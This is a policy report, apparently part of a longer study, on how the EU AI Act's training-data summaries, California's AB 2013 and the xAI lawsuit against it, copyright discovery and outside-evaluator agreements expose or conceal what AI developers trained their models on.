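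Providers give the amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band would include both GPT-3 and Olmo 3, although Olmo 3 trained on about 20 times as much text. The bands for images are divided at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours.

These figures measure the data after cleaning but before training, so they leave out repeated passes over the same text, such as GPT-3's passes over Wikipedia. So even an exact size would not give readers the number of training tokens they need to calculate compute with the rule of 6.

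A provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the provider used. For a company with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Wikipedia and collections the size of GPT-3's Books1 and Books2 would fall far below it. Small collections can still have a large effect on a model, or matter a great deal to the people who wrote them.

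The rules on crawling are more demanding. The provider must name its crawlers, describe how they treat paywalls and opt-out requests, and state when they collected the data. It must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it crawled and used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that had used 10 million domains would have to list a million of them, and the Commission suggests that providers could offer the list as a downloadable file.

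Even a complete list would leave out many authors, since a small website could easily be in the other 90 percent of domains. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. The list also covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or hired someone else to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a newspaper whose articles reached a model only through Common Crawl would not appear on the list.

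MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10 percent rule. The Commission's wording contributes to this uncertainty. It describes the answer in the explanatory notice as a summary of the main domains in "summarised narrative form", but the form's instructions call for a list of names, such as "example.com". The Commission also tells rightsholders, in its published answers to common questions, to expect a list of the top 10 percent. The evidence therefore favours the stricter reading, which requires a list, but a company that wants to reveal little can point to the looser wording.

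### How the Commission protected trade secrets

The Commission asks for less detail about sources that it considers commercially sensitive. For licensed data, a provider only has to state whether it has signed licences and for which types of media, since the licensors already know about the deals. The provider must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. It does not have to give the proportions of its training mix.

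Open Future, a European group that had proposed a stricter form, thought these protections went too far. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it acknowledged that the Commission had adopted its categories of data but complained that broad ranges had replaced precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Precise figures would have been far more useful to scientists, but they would also have revealed much of the data mix, so the Commission could not have required them without giving up its main protection for trade secrets.

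The Commission did not treat the fear of lawsuits as a reason for secrecy. One purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and a provider would undermine that purpose by leaving out a source because its owner might sue. A list of domains would reveal something about a company's crawling, but not how much text it took from each site or how often it trained the model on that text. The list could make the data easier to poison, as Google warned, though large and popular sites would be fairly obvious targets even without it.

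The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works. It could easily notice an empty field but might miss a source left out of a plausible answer.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026. It published its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July, 97 days after the deadline. These are its main answers:

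| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
| Latest date of collection | "Some data collected no later than February 2026" |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Commercial licences | "Other", with a description of partnerships |
| Other private datasets | Yes, but none named |
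| Crawler and period | GPTBot; about 2018 to December 2025 |
| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site only |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | From OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.4, and from unnamed third-party models |
| Other sources | Material that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created |
| Copyright opt-outs | GPTBot "is designed to respect" websites' instructions |
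| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automatic classifiers |

OpenAI chose the top band for all four types of data. These bands have no upper limit, so GPT-5.5's text could have totaled 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. OpenAI says the text includes general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and "other text". The Commission's examples of what to mention include fiction and press publications. OpenAI mentions neither, although "other text" could cover both.

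Common Crawl releases its collections in versions based on when it gathered the pages. OpenAI did not give a version or a link, or explain how it selected pages. It described its other public datasets only by type, such as scientific material and captioned images.

The form offers only "yes" and "no" for commercial licences, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. It explained that its partnerships may let it display third parties' content or use non-public material, such as archives, and that it does not seek partnerships solely for access to publicly available data. Answering "yes" would not have revealed any partner's name, and OpenAI gave no reason for avoiding the question. Perhaps it did not want to imply that it needs a licence to train on public text.

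OpenAI described the crawled domains as academic, research and patent repositories; legal and government resources; document-sharing services; community and general-interest sites; and regional portals. These categories could describe almost any large crawl of the web, and they don't show whether OpenAI collected a particular newspaper or discussion forum.

OpenAI was more specific about synthetic data, but only when it came from its own models. The Commission asks providers to name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate training data. OpenAI named GPT-5.4 but none of the third-party models it used. Some of these may not have been on the market, so OpenAI would not have had to name them. Still, a competitor who suspected OpenAI of training on its model's answers could not check this from the summary. OpenAI has itself accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on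 answers from OpenAI's models.

### What readers could do with it

A copyright holder who knows that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot can tell it not to visit her website in future. She can also search her server's records for past visits, because OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that GPTBot uses. But a visit would not prove that her text passed OpenAI's filters. She could also look for her site in Common Crawl, but unless she knew which version OpenAI used, she would not know which pages it had.

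The opt-outs leave similar gaps. OpenAI's crawled data goes back to about 2018, and OpenAI does not explain what it did with pages it collected before a site opted out. A novelist may be more worried about pirated copies of her work on other people's websites. OpenAI says it filtered out domains known for repeated copyright infringement, using a US government list of notorious piracy markets as one signal, but she cannot check whether this removed her book.

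A rightsholder cannot report a summary through the AI Office's public complaints tool, which does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that companies building AI systems on someone else's model have a separate channel for such complaints, and that employees and contractors can report violations anonymously. The Commission encourages rightsholders to try mediation or use the remedies available under copyright law.

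A privacy regulator can learn from the summary that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on text, images, audio and video from people's use of its products, and can compare this with what OpenAI told those users. It can't tell how many people's conversations OpenAI used, when they took place, or how much personal information the filters removed. The unnamed private datasets could also contain personal data. However, the regulator can ask OpenAI about these things directly, so a vague summary hinders it less than it would an author. The Commission says the summary does not replace the information companies must give people under data protection law.

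Scientists get the least from the summary. OpenAI's wording about February 2026 covers only "some data", so they can't test GPT-5.5 on questions written after that month and be fairly sure it had not seen them. The summary also mentions GPT-5.4, and teacher models can pass on unwanted behaviour. Researchers could look for GPT-5.4's behaviour in GPT-5.5, but they can't see the examples that might have caused it. They also can't search the data for test questions or learn what share of it came from each source. OpenAI published these shares for GPT-3 in 2020, when no law required it to.

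### How researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tried to find and grade every summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the form into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and important answers carry more weight. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade on whether people can find, understand and act on it.

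In January 2026 they found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers and from Microsoft:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
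| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the summary required by the AI Act, so the comparison may be a little unfair. But Microsoft answered the form's question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Many more companies published summaries before enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. Most of the 38 it had evaluated received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

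The faults in OpenAI's summary were common. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving a version, and none identified the specific websites it had crawled. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not use the summary to block it. Google published one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed differences between related models. In the section on illegal content, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the data for its Grok model.

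The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its other model documentation. The Commission requires providers to publish the summaries in a clearly visible place on their websites and alongside the model wherever they distribute it.

By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, with 46 thought to be missing. The grades for leading developers were still low:

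| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Apertus no longer ranked first, because a summary from the French company Pleias had earned an A+ in both categories. It also had an easier form to fill in than OpenAI, because the evaluators judged that the usefulness checks for private data, crawling, user data and synthetic data did not apply to it. Bria AI scored well after training only on licensed material, about which the Commission asks very little. The grades therefore measure how well a company answered the questions that applied to it, and a reader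 may learn little even from a summary with a high grade.

Even so, the Swiss developers showed that a small organisation can complete the form properly for a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's data is more complicated, but the effort of describing it had little to do with why OpenAI left out the version of Common Crawl or avoided a yes-or-no question.

The list of missing summaries includes models from IBM and Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can evidently be open about its models in other ways and still neglect this form. Some of the listed models may not need a separate summary, though, because the Commission lets providers use one document for several models if the content would be identical. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab that compiled the list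 acknowledged that this might be allowed if Sol was based on Luna. The list also includes gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the duty took effect.

### Companies that signed the code of practice

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In *MÖVE* (2026), Dalerci, Michael and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned technology company, assessed models for use in public administration. They scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, with a maximum of 42 points, and compared models from companies that had signed the code with models from those that had not.

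Signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and non-signatories' models 26.3. The signatories did better at explaining how customers should use a model but worse at describing how they had made it. They earned 45.1 percent of the points for training data, while non-signatories earned 51.2 percent. For compute and energy, signatories earned 5.6 percent and non-signatories 16.7 percent.

This doesn't prove that signing made anyone more secretive. Only four of the 13 developers in the sample had signed, and many of the models, such as GPT-4o, were older than the code. Dalerci and colleagues also suggest that a higher share of the non-signatories' models were open-weight, which usually come with more technical documentation. But a customer can't take a signature as a sign that the company will disclose its data or compute. Signing also doesn't replace the summary, which every provider has to publish.

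### The replies and the first enforcement

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The companies had some excuse at first, because the Commission had issued the form only nine days before the duty took effect. But by January the form had been available for almost six months, and much smaller developers had filled it in. That month the Commission questioned whether leading companies' vague disclosures met the rules (Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*).

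In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers behind the grading method, argued that well-funded laboratories should certainly be able to produce summaries. Some companies had published only a paragraph or two about training data in their other documents. After enforcement began, Euractiv covered the lab's August findings under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures".

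The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were required to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

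It is unclear how many companies received requests about missing summaries. Mondaq puts the number at more than 30, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave that figure for all the requests, including those about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that some were Chinese and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

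Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the AI Act "fully fit for purpose". But Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*) that the AI Office, with around 125 staff, needed far more people and technical expertise.

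Enforcement seems to have persuaded companies to publish summaries, but not yet to make them much more informative. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from three others, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, none of them higher than C+. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, received the same grades as the one for GPT-5.5.

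The AI Office sent its requests about summaries to companies that had published nothing, which put little pressure on companies that had filled in the form vaguely. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. An order to name the crawled domains would give authors and website owners the information they most obviously lack, and the Commission's instructions already call for naming them.

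## California's training-data law, the xAI lawsuit and copyright cases

California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general descriptions that named no datasets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, but the first ruling went against it. Copyright lawsuits have revealed far more specific facts, including that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

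### What AB 2013 requires

The law, usually called AB 2013 after its bill number, covers anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in California or substantially changes one, for instance by fine-tuning it. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, so it reaches GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI declined to describe in 2023. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. Mondaq lists the twelve items it must address, which fall into four groups:

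- *Origin:* the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, the period of collection, and the dates of first use.
- *Content:* the number of data points, the types of data point, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
- *Rights:* whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers.
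- *Purpose and processing:* how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

None of the items concerns a model's architecture or training compute. Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

California's law doesn't define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point", so one developer could count web pages and another could count tokens. The number of data points may be given as a general range. Unlike the EU's form, the law doesn't set bands for the amount of data or a percentage of domains to list. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the state's attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026. The law also has no enforcement clause of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely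 on California's general law against unfair competition.

AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets. SB 53, a separate California law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's summary briefly covers all twelve items, while Anthropic's addresses each in turn and gives more context. Both describe the data by broad type: publicly available information, non-public data from partners, data from users and paid workers, and synthetic data. OpenAI states that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" and some data in the public domain. Anthropic adds that it collects web pages with its own crawler, that personal information is only "incidentally" present, and that its approach to public content is standard in the industry.

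OpenAI could have written more without much harm. In July it named Common Crawl in its EU summary for GPT-5.5, so it is very unlikely to have considered that name a valuable secret in January.

Will Orr, who studies how developers build datasets, finds the early summaries vague. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Orr writes that copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company used their work, and that readers cannot use such documents to compare how different datasets might affect particular groups of people. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, is slightly more hopeful. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might find a dataset and a collection period to check, but only if the developer names the dataset. The law does not require a searchable list of works.

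xAI posted a limited summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. The company says this document reveals none of its trade secrets, but fears that California will find it insufficient.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that xAI's data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, and therefore property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, and AB 2013 provides no compensation for the loss.

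xAI calls this an outright ("per se") taking, as if the state had seized land. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of no case in which anyone had won that argument for trade secrets. xAI's fallback is that the law is a "regulatory" taking. For this, courts weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

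The main precedent on expectations is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but found that Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy only for data it submitted while federal law expressly promised confidentiality. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, and a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. xAI's complaint is therefore fairly strong for Grok-1, released in November 2023, but much weaker for Grok-4, released in July 2025, ten months after the governor signed the law. However, some of the same data may have gone into both models.

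To win on this point, a company has to show several things about its list of sources:

1. Competitors do not generally know the information.
2. It is valuable because they do not know it.
3. The company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.
4. The company can identify the secret specifically enough to separate it from common knowledge in the field.
5. The law really would force the company to reveal that secret, rather than something more general.

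xAI gave detailed evidence on the third point. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and they can open only the datasets they need and only for as long as a project lasts. On the others it mostly relied on hypothetical examples. One developer might train a legal model on court websites, it suggested, while another also used less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, and gained an advantage.

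Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and had not claimed that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

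xAI could try to fix this by describing its data to the judge confidentially, as companies often do in trade-secret cases. Even then, many sources would fail the test. Every serious competitor knows about Common Crawl, for example. A source that no rival has thought of using is a better candidate. An unusual combination of well-known sources can also qualify, and a list of every dataset with its exact size would reveal much of the mix. But AB 2013 permits ranges and does not clearly require a separate figure for each dataset.

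The state answered that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic support that reading. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for such general information to count as a trade secret, and Sokhansanj writes that if the state accepts these summaries, xAI will have to explain why its own would reveal more. But the state had not promised to accept them. It also declined to rule out action against xAI, which is why Bernal found that the company had the right to sue.

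### Compelled speech

xAI's First Amendment argument came closer to success. The right to free speech includes a right not to speak, and courts judge laws that compel speech by one of three standards. Under "strict scrutiny" the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and such laws usually fail. Under an intermediate test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no broader than necessary. The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. It mainly requires the disclosure to be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

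xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some purposes over others. It also argues that California wants to expose "bias" in datasets in order to influence what models say. One of its precedents is a 2024 ruling in favour of X Corp., Musk's social media company, against a Californian law that required reports on how platforms moderate content.

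Bernal rejected the argument about bias because the passage xAI quoted came from a trade union federation's lobbying, not from the law or a legislator. He agreed that laws requiring companies to inform the public directly normally face strict scrutiny. But he thought this law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people decide which AI product to use, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

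xAI had claimed that no ordinary consumer could learn anything useful from information about datasets, and that the real beneficiaries would be its competitors. The judge thought this strained credulity. Hattingh points out, for instance, that the dates of collection can show where a model's knowledge may be out of date. The judge was less sure whether the law was broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but not the likelihood it needed for an early order.

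California's two defences are in tension. If a page of generalities satisfies the law, xAI loses no trade secrets, but consumers learn very little, so it is harder to argue that the law directly advances their interests. The law is much more useful if it requires the names and sizes of datasets, but then xAI has stronger grounds to object. The *Zauderer* test would make this less of a problem for the state, since it does not require such a close fit between a law and its purpose.

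### Vagueness

xAI also argues that the law is too vague to obey. A company can't tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, or whether "yes" is a sufficient answer to the question about intellectual property. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which xAI says is a far larger category.

Bernal was not persuaded. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of topics can give fair warning even if it is not exhaustive. He left some questions open, such as whether a developer that builds another company's model into its own system must describe that model's training data. The attorney general could resolve most of these questions with a few pages of guidance.

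### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the required information is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

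A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups supported the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which compares the summaries to a list of ingredients and asks the court to apply the relaxed *Zauderer* standard. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also favours a relaxed standard.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), by two of the coalition's lawyers, gives an example. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and they could do so only because they could look inside it. This is a good argument for naming datasets, since people who learned that a model used this one would know to ask about it. It is a weaker argument for the summaries OpenAI and Anthropic posted, which would not have revealed the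 dataset's name.

The test the court chooses could affect laws that matter more for safety. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that strict scrutiny could endanger almost any disclosure law, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to challenge and delay such laws in court.

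At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Since the appeal concerns only the refusal to block the law for now, a win for California would not necessarily end the case, and xAI could still gather better evidence that its datasets are unusual.

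### What copyright cases brought out

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI have used this process, called discovery, to examine data the company has never described publicly.

In September 2024 the court in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, set rules under which the plaintiffs' representatives could inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. xAI cites the order as evidence that courts regard such data as a trade secret. But a protective order of this kind prevents possible harm while the case continues, without deciding whether the data is a trade secret, and this one gave the plaintiffs' side access to the data.

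*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and later searched for its articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, its lawyers told the court that they and another newspaper group had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers said they could not use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a system change the newspapers had requested. These are the parties' accounts, not findings by the court.

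The authors' cases also revealed that OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, the two unidentified collections in GPT-3's training data. In documents that became public in May 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it was no longer using them. The authors allege that the books came from Library Genesis, a large pirate library, and that OpenAI deleted them for legal reasons. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. She found that OpenAI had lost the right to keep the messages confidential by giving shifting accounts of its reasons. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. The order concerned evidence, and Wang did not find that OpenAI had destroyed the collections to hide piracy.

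In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites, including at least five million from Library Genesis. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training Claude on books and scanning the purchased copies were both "fair use", a legal exception to copyright. He ruled that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

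In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, without admitting liability. The settlement came to roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, before legal fees. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was deliberate. Damages for that many works could have totaled between about $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even though the court had ruled in its favor on training.

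Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was fair use. Chhabria stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments, and that others might win by showing that AI-written books harm the market for theirs. Meta's staff had discussed their use of Library Genesis in internal documents disclosed in the case. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed about training (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

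Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Legal exposure as a reason for secrecy

Developers rarely say that they withhold their sources to avoid being sued. Throughout its motion, xAI gives competition as its reason, as Sutskever did when Vincent asked him about GPT-4's data. A lawyer would advise against citing the risk of a lawsuit, since it might sound like an admission.

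There is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that developers withhold training data for legal reasons. If Anthropic had published a list of its sources in 2022, authors would have learned two years before they sued that it had taken books from Library Genesis. Orr agrees with Wan and colleagues that copyright cases encourage developers to say less. OpenAI has also announced many licensing deals with news publishers, from which rivals can learn what data it considers worth paying for. A company worried only about competition would have good reason to keep these deals quiet too. But announcing them can improve a company's reputation, so OpenAI's openness about them does not prove that it withholds other data for legal reasons.

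Fear of lawsuits is also a poor reason for the public to accept. Hiding a source from its owner goes beyond protecting a trade secret the company developed, because it prevents a court from deciding whether the company had the right to use that source. Developers can fairly reply that disclosure would attract expensive claims even where their use was lawful. That risk is greatest while courts disagree about whether training is lawful, and would shrink if appeals courts settled the question. But the Bartz settlement arose from how Anthropic had acquired the books, and a company that had bought or licensed its copies would have had much less to fear from naming them.

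Discovery is a poor substitute for publication. It requires plaintiffs with the money for a long case, it happens years after training, and protective orders keep most of what lawyers see from the public. Unlike AB 2013, though, discovery lets lawyers question the company's answers and ask a judge to demand better ones.

### Do lists of sources make companies accountable?

Some researchers who favour transparency think laws like AB 2013 aim at the wrong thing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between the intended and actual effects of such laws.

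The information a law requires can fall short of the law's goals. Telling people that a dataset contains personal information may help them choose a product, but it doesn't let them find out whether the dataset contains their own. They would need what Shen and colleagues call "membership access", a search service similar to OLMoTrace that lets people check whether a particular document was in the training data. An author would also find this much more useful than a list of sources.

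Enforcement is another gap. Outsiders can't reliably check a summary by questioning the model, which may have memorised a text without ever repeating it. They also can't tell from its answers whether people agreed to the use of their data or how much the workers who labelled it were paid. Complaints from workers and data suppliers may be the only practical check.

Finally, publishing information may not change anything. Shen and colleagues cite research on other mandatory disclosures, which found that people often ignore or misunderstand what companies are required to tell them. Developers may also formally comply without changing their practices.

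Orr objects that even a complete list would show what a dataset contains but not why. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to collect. Research on other crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. Documents written afterwards tend to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, so readers cannot see where the developer could have chosen differently.

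This is a good argument for asking more about how developers choose their data. But explaining why a company chose each source and how it filtered the text would help competitors far more than naming the sources, so xAI's trade-secret argument would be much stronger against a law that required such an explanation. The names alone are also more useful than Orr allows. A novelist who learns that a developer used Library Genesis can consult a lawyer without knowing why the developer chose it.

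Disclosure rules also burden small developers. AB 2013 applies to a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model as well as to OpenAI, and the start-up may not know what the original data contained. Another Californian bill, AB 412, would have gone further and required developers to document the copyrighted works they had used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it as a threat to small developers, and the legislature postponed it in 2025 (Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). Checking who owns every text on the web would be very difficult, but naming the main datasets is much easier, and the largest companies have the least excuse for not doing it.

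## Disclosure to evaluators, regulators and investors

The secure room in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* let a few people examine OpenAI's training data without making it public. Companies and governments now use similar arrangements outside the courts. Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, the EU can ask for a confidential account of a model's architecture, data and compute, and Anthropic has told investors how much it spends on computing. So far the public has learned conclusions and totals from these arrangements, but almost no technical facts about any particular model.

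### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

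On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought much more control in private (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

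The companies feared that evaluators who worked inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. The looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra, for example, interests both competitors and safety researchers. Another person told Reuters that this overlap had already led to arguments and redactions.

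Anthropic replied that the report described some of its discussions inaccurately. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

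A right to approve a report gives a developer much more power than a right to redact it, because the developer can suppress a conclusion by withholding approval, while redaction mainly hides evidence. The difference shrinks if the developer alone decides what is confidential. Reuters saw one contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

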